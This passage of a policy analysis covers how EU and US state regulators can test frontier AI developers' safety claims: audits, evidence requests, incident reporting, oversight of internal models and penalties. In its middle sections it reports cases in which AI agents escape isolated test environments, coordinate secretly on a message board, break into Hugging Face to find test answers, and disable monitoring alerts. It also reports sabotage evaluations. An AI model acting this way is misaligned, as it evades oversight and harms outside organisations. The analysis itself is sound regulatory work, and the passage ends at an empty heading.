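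The companies may also dispute the regulator's right to ask about the incidents. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contest how far the Act reaches because the agents were still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* conceded that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. A regulator could largely avoid this dispute by asking about the published evaluation of a model already on sale in the EU.

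### What reaches California and New York

Under California's SB 53, developers file confidential reports of critical safety incidents with the state's Office of Emergency Services, which normally deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. The office may share these filings with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. It does not receive the test records behind a transparency report, and the law doesn't appear to give it its own power to demand them.

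In all three states, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. That duty may not cover transcripts, failed runs or drafts that were never part of the document, so an official who expects to request such records should first send a letter asking the company to preserve them. California can use its general investigative powers to compel a company to produce them, and it has already served a subpoena on OpenAI.

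The RAISE Act also lets New York's office make rules. The office could, for instance, try to require large developers to keep their test transcripts for a set period, or to file a fuller account of any test they rely on to claim that a model is below a threshold. It would have to show that the rule served the law's aims, and a developer might challenge the rule in court. But a rule would apply to every large developer from a known date, which could spare the office from arguing with each company over a separate demand.

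The incident reports New York will receive will probably contain little test evidence. Developers have to give the date, the reasons the event qualifies as an incident, whether it was associated with internal use, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. An official could still use a report to challenge an earlier safety claim. If a developer had said its model couldn't attack well-defended networks, and then reported that the model had attacked one, the official would know which evaluation to ask for.

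The public won't see these reports because they are exempt from New York's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The New York office will publish a yearly summary of the incident reports, with its observations on the safety of frontier models.

Officials outside New York may be able to get unpublished evidence from the state's AI office. The office can share incident reports and risk summaries with other governmental entities at its discretion, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already have. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office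 is part of the Department of Financial Services.

Under the proposal, other states would not have to build their own secure systems, and they could more easily notice when a company had told two regulators different things. But New York can share only what it receives, which is mostly incident reports and summaries. The states would also need to agree on who may read a report and how to handle requests for it under another state's public records law. A developer that feared a leak in any one state might write vaguer summaries for all of them.

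### Compliance audits and repeated tests

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which The Paypers describes as a "safety compliance audit". A compliance auditor checks whether the developer did what the law and its own safety framework required, but doesn't necessarily test the model.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a biology test with safeguards off and ten attempts at each question. An auditor could examine the logs and confirm that the developer ran the test that way, recorded the scores correctly and sent them to the right committee. The developer would pass the audit even if its prompts were so poor that the model scored far below its ability. An outside tester who repeated the test with better prompts might find that the model was over the framework's threshold, but wouldn't learn whether the developer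 had followed its own procedures.

A compliance audit is better than a repeated test for checking a company's claim that it followed its framework, but the test is better for checking a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. To check a claim that safeguards are sufficient, an official needs some of both, because outside testers can try to break the filters, but only someone with access to the company's records can tell how quickly it bans users who break them.

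A favourable audit could mislead the public if the developer presents it as proof that its model is safe. That risk depends largely on how much of the audit report the developer must publish and how much it may redact. Before relying on an Illinois audit, an official should find out which requirements the auditor examined, what records it saw, and whether it repeated any evaluations. If the developer relied on an equivalent federal standard instead, the official should also check which rules the auditor applied.

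Two California measures of September 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, concern who carries out such checks. As first drafted in 2025, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would list them publicly and accept complaints about them. The first draft of SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. Legislators later amended both, so officials should work only from the final texts. A regulator could use a register of auditors to spot conflicts of interest, but would learn little from it about how thoroughly anyone had tested a model.

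### Drafting a request

A regulator is more likely to get a useful answer if it asks about one claim rather than demanding everything a company has on safety. A suitable one is OpenAI's unsupported statement that GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its version of GPT-5.5 with extra training in biology, has "comparable" capabilities outside that field. To settle the matter for cybersecurity, a regulator could request:

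1. a list of every cyber test that OpenAI ran on GPT-Rosalind-5.5 before release, published or not, or a written statement that it ran none;
2. both models' scores on each test, with the exact model version, number of attempts, tools, computing limit and active safeguards;
3. complete records of 50 attempts by each model, chosen at random by the regulator from a numbered list;
4. a description of the extra training, including how much computing it used, whether the data included software or security material, and whether it changed how often the model refuses requests;
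5. the internal document in which staff concluded that the models were comparable, with its date, any disagreement, and the size of difference they would have considered important;
6. access to both models without safeguards, for at least 20 business days, for a tester the regulator chooses.

If OpenAI ran no cyber tests on the new model, its answer to the first request will show that it inferred "comparable" from the model's training. The inference might still be reasonable, but OpenAI would then have to defend it, and the main evidence would be the description of the training.

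If OpenAI did run the tests, the regulator should decide how large a difference it would accept before looking at the scores. Suppose each model attempted 40 tasks and solved 30. Their scores are identical, but the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about ±19 percentage points for the true difference. Narrowing that to ±5 points would take nearly 600 tasks per model. Few developers have that many good cyber tasks, so the regulator would have to accept a rougher answer or look closely at the transcripts.

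The regulator should choose which transcripts it sees, because a company asked for examples may pick flattering ones. It should also ask for the internal document as it stood on the release date, since an explanation written afterwards shows only what the company can argue now.

If GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is on the EU market, the Commission could probably make all six requests, though it would normally ask for documents before demanding access to the model. A state official would have more trouble with the last request, because none of the three state laws clearly lets a regulator test a model. The official could still ask OpenAI to agree to a test, or ask whether an outside tester had already run one.

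### The price of confidentiality

There are good reasons to keep much of this evidence private. Transcripts from a biology test may contain dangerous instructions, and a description of how a filter works would help people get around it. Companies may also write more frankly when their rivals can't read the report, and a confidential report that includes their doubts about a test is more useful to a regulator than a public one that omits them.

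Outside readers can't correct evidence that only the regulator sees. Outsiders found the problems with o3's virology score, Meta's hacking scores and Anthropic's employee survey. If only a few busy officials had read this evidence, some of the problems might have gone unnoticed.

Recent experience in the EU also shows that companies can file reports and still leave a regulator poorly informed. Virkkunen told ECO that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She suggested that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A regulator that relied only on confidential reports would not have known they were incomplete.

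An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, makes the related criticism that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories, who include three civil society groups and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. The groups are campaigning for stricter enforcement, but their criticism does apply to a Model Report, which is the developer's own account, however detailed it is.

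Regulators can reduce the drawbacks of secrecy without publishing the files. They could announce which claims they examined, what kinds of records they saw, and whether the evidence supported each claim. They could also show the most technical material to several outside experts under a duty of confidentiality. The EU's existing scientific panel could review this material, as could New York's new research centre at Binghamton. If a company objected to a public finding, the regulator could ask which sentence would cause harm and remove it.

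### Who will read the files

The AI Office has more people for this work than the states do, but not many. Before the office's enforcement powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The Commission added 38 people at the end of July, according to Financial Express. The safety staff would number 78 if all of them joined it, or about 51 if they were spread across the office in the same proportion as before. The safety staff's work covers much more than weapons and cyberattacks, since the systemic risks that Fortune (2026) lists also include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

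In September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for New York's AI office, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The state promised more staff within months, and technology and cybersecurity experts from the wider department were already helping. Large developers will have to pay assessments to the state, and the Binghamton centre has $55 million in donations and capital. New York may therefore find it easier to pay for expertise than to recruit people before the first filings arrive in 2027. No comparable staffing figure has emerged for California's Office of Emergency Services.

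The number of reports looks manageable for the AI Office. The nine launches discussed earlier, by four developers from February to September 2026, average slightly more than one a month. Even with updates and other companies' models, 50 people could read every Model Report carefully.

Regulators couldn't read all the evidence behind the reports. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks, a model could process up to 100 million tokens in a single attempt. That is roughly 75 million words, which would take one person about 5,000 hours to read, although much of it may be repeated text. Officials will have to sample transcripts or search them with software, and they will need people who can recognize a botched test. A regulator with ten experienced evaluators would probably learn more from a developer's files than one with fifty generalists, so the number of staff who have run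 such tests is a better measure of its ability to check a claim than its published headcount.

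## Checking models that are still inside the company

A company can train, test and use a model internally for months before any customer has access to it. During that time, the company does not have to publish a transparency report, because California, New York and Illinois require one only when a model is deployed. But an unreleased model can still cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had never planned to release the model mainly responsible.

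### What California requires before release

SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a company makes it available to third parties for purposes beyond development or testing, so even heavy use by the company's own staff doesn't count. A company that never offers the model to outsiders never has to publish a transparency report for it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's research model as "internal-only" and comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol exceeds California's computing threshold, the research model probably does too, but the public would still have no right to its test results.

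Some duties apply earlier. A large developer's safety framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", and how it manages risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These promises are as binding as the rest of the framework, but the statute doesn't define extensive internal use, so the company decides when its review is due.

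Every three months, large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, unless they notify the office in writing of "another reasonable schedule". A company that hasn't assessed a new research model may have nothing to report about it. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only staff with a specific need may read them. The statute, in the copy held by AGORA, expressly lets the office pass incident reports and employees' reports to other agencies but doesn't list these summaries, so it is less clear whether another regulator could see them.

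The remaining duty is to report critical safety incidents. The statute recognises four:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't apply within an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

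A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It can amend its first report later, so it need not wait until it fully understands the incident.

Members of the public can also file reports, so Hugging Face could have filed one. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. From January 2027 it will give the governor and legislature a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents. Even if a developer reports an incident on time, the public may never learn from the state which company was involved.

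### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

OpenAI had reduced several models' safeguards to measure how well they could hack. It intended the test environments to be cut off from the internet and the agents to work separately. The agents found ways to communicate with one another and reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents obtained limited private data and credentials from Hugging Face but did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

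| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent left the first message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage caused by the agents |
| 8 July | OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected system, and agents regained internet access the same day |
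| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its models' role |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published their own |

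OpenAI told the public on 21 July, a delay of one day if counted from 20 July and about eight weeks if counted from late May. The company acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of what the earlier team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as OpenAI missing several warnings and failing to act on them.

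The late-May activity was not yet an attack on another company, so it would be unfair to say OpenAI knew about the breach by then. But it shows a difficulty with any deadline that runs from discovery. One team may know about an incident long before the people who would report it do, and SB 53 doesn't specify whose knowledge counts.

Accounts of the discovery also conflict. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised the alarm and that it notified Hugging Face. The alert logs and the first messages between the companies should settle the question. A regulator would need both, because The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face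 systems, companies say* establishes only the public sequence of events. It reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement by 16 July and that OpenAI came forward five days later.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they state that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they note. The report is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour, but much weaker evidence about how OpenAI handled the warnings, because the edition published by Redwood Research gives its scope as 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the signs in late May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network, which lasted until 19 July.

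METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, what training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

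### Whether OpenAI had to report the breach

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His statement is the only known official interpretation of how the reporting duty applies to this incident.

Most of the definition supports him. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that anyone was hurt. An unsupervised cyberattack is a catastrophic risk only if it could pass the law's thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Nothing made public about Hugging Face comes near those figures. A lawyer could argue that a smaller loss is still harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. But then developers could have to report minor break-ins to the state, which seems hard to reconcile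 with the other high thresholds in the definition.

It is less clear whether the provision on deceptive models applies. The agents plainly got around OpenAI's controls, but exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily using "deceptive techniques against" OpenAI. For the provision to apply, their conduct would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator could find some support for this in OpenAI's own description of the incident as a "warning shot" and as evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions no human directed.

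KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also says the breach fell outside the law because the statute "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This reads the exclusion too broadly. It appears only in the provision on deception and covers only evaluations designed to bring out deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking of prepared targets. KQED describes another case that fits the exclusion better, in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then reached the wider internet as well. The exclusion might cover the escape he asked for, but the model's further access to the internet is harder to classify.

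Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible but open to dispute. He also spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their detailed reports, so the office has good reason to reconsider the question of deception.

A later disclosure may come closer to meeting the definition. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened in ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply, but the state would still have to show deception and an increased catastrophic risk. Because incident reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

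The law is so narrow partly for political reasons. Legislators narrowed several of the bill's definitions and dropped independent audits to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong. By September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

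### How long other incidents took to become public

The public may learn of an incident late because the developer was slow to notice it, which points to weak monitoring, or because the developer noticed it but was slow to tell anyone, which points to a problem with disclosure. The table separates these two delays as far as possible. A question mark means that a regulator would have to ask the developer for the date. The regulator should also confirm the Medicare and Google dates against the original statements.

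| Incident in 2026 | Began | Developer learned of it | Developer told someone outside | Days from start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 10 |
| Agents reach an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | ? | 10 September, to the government | 84 |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | April | ? | 30 July, to the public | 91 to 120 |
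| Google's incident | May | ? | About 19 September, when Google confirmed it | About 111 to 141 |

The figures for Anthropic and Google are ranges because the day of the month is missing. Both companies may have told the affected organisations privately before making a public statement, in which case the delay that mattered most to the victims was shorter.

In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its models were responsible and one more day to say so. Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion on its own.

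The Medicare case shows why the missing dates matter. California's complaint lists "foreign government databases storing sensitive health information" among the systems that OpenAI's agents attacked or entered, which seems to fit the Australian portal. If OpenAI knew by late June, it waited more than two months to tell the Australian government. If it found the incident only when it reviewed old records after 20 July, it took at most 52 days, which would still be slow, but more of the fault would lie with its monitoring.

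SB 53's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so the law doesn't limit how long discovery can take. A company that monitors its agents badly could discover an attack three months after it happened, report it two weeks later and still meet the deadline. A regulator should therefore ask for the date of the earliest relevant alert or staff message, and the date when the company says it understood what had happened.

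Public disclosures also leave out an unknown number of incidents. California's attorney general, who has since sued OpenAI, alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those cases may have been minor. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the challenge has "been identified by every major AI lab". If so, other developers' silence is poor evidence that their models have stayed contained. Meta also disclosed a breakout shortly after OpenAI did, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

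### Monitoring and incident reports

OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models that developers are still training or evaluating. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, and to strengthen security throughout development.

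This would address the delay in detection, which current law doesn't cover. But OpenAI's published wording requires monitoring without requiring the developer to report what it finds. An amendment would need to require both monitoring and reporting, with a lower threshold for reports. A sensible threshold would be any unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems, whether or not anyone suffers a loss. Under that threshold, the Hugging Face breach would have been reportable on the day OpenAI discovered its models' role.

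Escapes that stay inside the company are harder to handle. If developers had to report every agent that reached a forbidden website, the state could receive hundreds of trivial reports. A monthly count with a short description of the worst cases would be easier to read and might have drawn attention to what OpenAI's team saw in late May.

Governor Gavin Newsom's advisers have proposed going further. After the incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years before, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, call for wider incident reporting, and for independent testing and verification during training and development as well as deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety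 Standards* (2026) reports. The state would set the baseline standards, which SB 53 leaves to each company. These are proposals for legislation, so developers don't have to follow them yet.

The sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws doubted that governments could act fast enough. In a letter on 4 September (quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026), they asked the leading companies to negotiate a common framework for the pace of development, which third parties would verify. Such a pact would not need a vote in any legislature, but a company could leave it without breaking the law.

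### Reports triggered by internal use

A legislature could instead require a transparency report when a company begins using a model extensively internally. This would cover models the company never intends to sell. Officials would get the same risk assessments they now receive at release, but early enough that the company could still change how it uses the model.

Deciding when to require a report is difficult. Companies train many experimental models, and a full report on each would be wasteful. The law could require reports only for models that are more capable than any the company has already reported on, or that have access to the company's code and computing systems. Even then, a report at the start of internal use would have come too late to prevent the first escapes at OpenAI, because an agent had already left the first message for other agents during a training run.

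A developer could make a safety case earlier, before it trains or tests a risky model. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough under stated conditions. The developer would have to explain why the model couldn't escape, how staff would notice if it did, and who could stop the work.

OpenAI's own findings suggest what such a case should have covered. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. A reviewer might have asked what a persistent agent would do when it couldn't find a legitimate answer, though that question is easier to think of in hindsight. A review in early July would have been more realistic, since OpenAI knew by then that agents had caused an outage, and it resumed the cyber tests after rebuilding the system.

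Safety cases have a circular problem, however. A developer tests a model to find out what it can do, but must already know roughly what it can do to argue that the test is safe. Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about models that act on their own apply here too. The developer can partly address the circularity by assuming the model is much more capable than it expects, starting in a strictly isolated environment, and relaxing the conditions only after reviewing the early results. This takes longer, and isolation may hide some of the model's capabilities.

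### Regular risk reports

Some reporting already happens on a schedule or apart from a launch. Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports, including the one whose employee survey METR criticised, separately from its system cards. METR's report on agents inside four companies was not tied to a launch either. Most safety reports from OpenAI, Google and Meta accompany a particular model, and OpenAI's detailed August account of the breach was a response to a single event. The six-monthly updates to Model Reports under the EU Code are confidential and begin only after a model reaches the EU market.

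Regular reports would be most useful to a regulator if they disclosed whether the company has an internal model clearly more capable than any it sells. Each report should also give the number of incidents since the previous one and describe which internal activity the company monitors, since a low count could otherwise reflect a lack of monitoring.

Reports every six months would be too infrequent to replace incident reports. At OpenAI, 60 days passed between the first message on 12 May and the start of the attack on Hugging Face. But regular reports would give officials a record to compare with later claims. If a developer had written in the spring that its test environments were isolated, for example, a regulator could examine that statement after a summer breach.

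### Objections on security and cost

Reports on unreleased models could help rivals and thieves. A company that describes its best internal model reveals how far its research has got and what might be worth stealing. A report on a breakout could also show outsiders a weakness before the company has fixed it.

This is a good argument for confidential reports and for delaying some details, but a much weaker one for complete silence. A company can report that its agents entered another organisation's systems without describing how. OpenAI's timeline shows this is workable. The company told a software supplier about one flaw by 8 July, publicly named its models on 21 July, and held back the technical account until 26 August. A new duty could also use California's existing redaction rules.

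Cost is a more serious objection to constant monitoring and outside testing. OpenAI reported that its stronger controls required "substantial engineering work" and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In the same article, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warned that such rules could create a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would need to hire more safety staff and buy monitoring technology. He accepted, however, that the protections may be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point about small companies when it opposed state requirements in 2025.

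A legislature could reduce this problem by limiting the most expensive duties to large developers, as SB 53 does with its revenue threshold. But that would exempt a well-funded company with little revenue, whose unreleased model could be just as dangerous. Reporting break-ins would cost such a company little in most months, so there is a strong case for requiring it of every frontier developer, even if continuous monitoring and outside tests are required only of the largest.

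## Acting on a gap between claim and evidence

When a developer's evidence doesn't support its safety claim, the right response depends on what went wrong. The developer may have copied a figure wrongly, drawn too strong a conclusion from a weak test, failed to follow its own safety framework or released a dangerous model, and only some of these are illegal.

### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Who can use it | Main limit |
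|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a correction | A wrong figure, or a conclusion stronger than the results | Anyone | The developer can refuse |
| Investigate | A gap that only internal records can explain | The European Commission and state attorneys general | It is slow, and the answers may be thin |
| Seek penalties under an AI law | A missing report, a misleading statement or a broken framework | The Commission, California's attorney general and, from 2027, enforcers in New York and Illinois | The regulator must show that the developer broke a specific rule |
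| Sue under general consumer law | Public assurances that don't match what the company did | State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and sometimes private groups | A court must agree that the conduct was unlawful, unfair or misleading |
| Restrict the model | A serious danger that a better report wouldn't reduce | The Commission within the EU, or a court | It requires evidence about the model as well as the report |

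A request for a correction is easy to make. It should name the sentence, the evidence against it and the change the official wants. METR had no legal power over Anthropic when it objected to the company's account of its employee survey, but by the following month METR expected Anthropic to correct a false statement. The British lawmakers who wrote to Google got only an assurance that the company was keeping its commitments. If a developer corrects a statement, it should date the change and keep the old text online, because a regulator may later need to prove what the public was told.

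The request also makes stronger action easier later, because a developer that repeats a claim after an official has pointed out the error will find it much harder to use California's good-faith defence.

Officials don't have to take these steps in order. If a model is already helping people attack hospitals, they should act before settling the wording of its system card. But penalties need evidence that the developer broke a rule or its own framework, while restrictions need evidence that the model is dangerous, and either can be true without the other.

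### What the penalties amount to

In California, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for this penalty, so a watchdog group that spots a violation has to persuade that office to act. Illinois will allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

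For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which such a company takes in about every 26 minutes. A $1 million fine is unlikely to change when the company launches a model, although the publicity and document demands that come with a case might.

The maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which the California statute doesn't settle. For a company that used a model internally for 90 days without safeguards its framework required, the maximum would be $1 million if the court counted one violation and $90 million if it counted each day separately. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

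### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early dispute over California's law turned on a few words in OpenAI's safety framework. It developed in these steps:

1. OpenAI's April 2025 framework required safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cyber.
2. From 1 January 2026, SB 53 required large developers to follow their published frameworks.
3. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cyber.
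4. Within five days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put the misalignment safeguards in place.
5. OpenAI replied that its framework didn't require them for this model, because the model lacked long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

OpenAI had anticipated the problem in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it meant that the safeguards "are needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy". If the framework included that condition, OpenAI may have complied; otherwise, the High rating alone was enough to trigger the requirement.

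OpenAI didn't claim to have met the requirement. It had been monitoring internal use of its Codex models for five months, but the system reviewed the models' activity only after it happened. OpenAI conceded in the card that such monitoring doesn't prevent harm as adequate safeguards for internal use would. The monitoring covered all internal Codex use with standard set-ups, which suggests that use was widespread, though OpenAI didn't say how many users there were. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the framework meant and whether the model had long-range autonomy.

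The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. OpenAI acknowledged that a reader could think the safeguards applied "regardless of long range autonomy capabilities of a model" and promised to make the extra condition more explicit in future versions. Nolan reported that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

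OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule better. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company, and a model that hacks well but loses track of its task after an hour could hardly do either. But the autonomy condition can be sensible without being part of what the company promised. Internal documents from 2025 would be the best evidence of whether it was. OpenAI's account is credible if staff discussed the condition while drafting the framework, but it looks more like an excuse if the condition first appeared shortly before the launch.

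Even on its own reading, OpenAI needs good evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust test or threshold for this ability, and wrote that the model's results on emulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US testing center, CAISI, also saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of security analysis. A test run by security specialists is very different from a secret campaign inside a company, but the result makes it harder to treat the question as settled.

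OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cyber. It treated the model as High in cyber because it couldn't rule that level out, but it took the lack of evidence on autonomy as a reason not to apply the safeguards. It would probably have applied them if it had used the cyber standard for autonomy too.

Apollo Research's sabotage tests give another reason for caution. GPT-5.3-Codex had an average best-of-ten score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo noted that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". The tasks were short and Apollo told the model to commit sabotage, so the scores don't show that it would do so without being told to or could keep it up for days.

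### How a court might treat the ambiguity

The good-faith defence in SB 53 applies to statements, so it could protect OpenAI's public claim to be "confident in our compliance" if that belief was reasonable. It doesn't excuse a developer for failing to follow its framework, so OpenAI could still owe a penalty if it didn't follow its own.

Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A safety framework isn't a contract, but there is a similar reason to interpret an unclear one against the developer, which wrote it and would otherwise benefit from vague drafting. OpenAI could answer that a court shouldn't penalise a company under a rule whose meaning was uncertain, but that argument is weaker when the company wrote the rule.

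SB 53 allows developers to change their frameworks, but OpenAI would have trouble arguing that its note did so, because it presented the note as an explanation of what the framework had always meant. A change made in February also couldn't excuse internal use in January.

An attorney general could narrow the dispute by asking for:

- the framework as it stood on the first day of large-scale internal use;
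- drafts and messages that mention long-range autonomy, with their dates;
- the scores on the proxy tests, and the score that would have led OpenAI to apply the safeguards;
- the number of employees using the model and the systems it could reach.

It isn't publicly known whether the attorney general asked for any of this. His office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No public penalty or finding followed, so the case is a precedent for making an allegation under SB 53 but doesn't settle how to read a framework.

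The issue returned after the Hugging Face breach. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. By then, OpenAI's reading of the framework was a weaker defense, because the models in the breach included GPT-5.6, and METR's lowest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. If OpenAI rated those models High in cyber, it would have to explain why they too lacked long-range autonomy, or argue that the tests weren't large-scale internal use.

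### California's investigation of OpenAI

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was more open about his interest after the breach. Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reported on 30 September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the formal investigation and a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, to September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates the subpoena to October. Both may be right, because Bonta's complaint refers to more than one subpoena.

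In that complaint, the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI had said after receiving a subpoena that it would provide information about the breach and its response. Until a court compares the questions with the answers, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI withheld information it had to provide or the state asked for too much.

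One point of dispute is that OpenAI, according to Bonta, refused to give detailed information about all of the more than 80 losses of control it had admitted. A regulator in this position could start by asking for a list of each incident's date, the model involved, the systems it reached and the day staff noticed. A company would find this harder to refuse than a demand for every record, and the regulator could use the list to choose which incidents to examine fully.

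### What the lawsuit alleges

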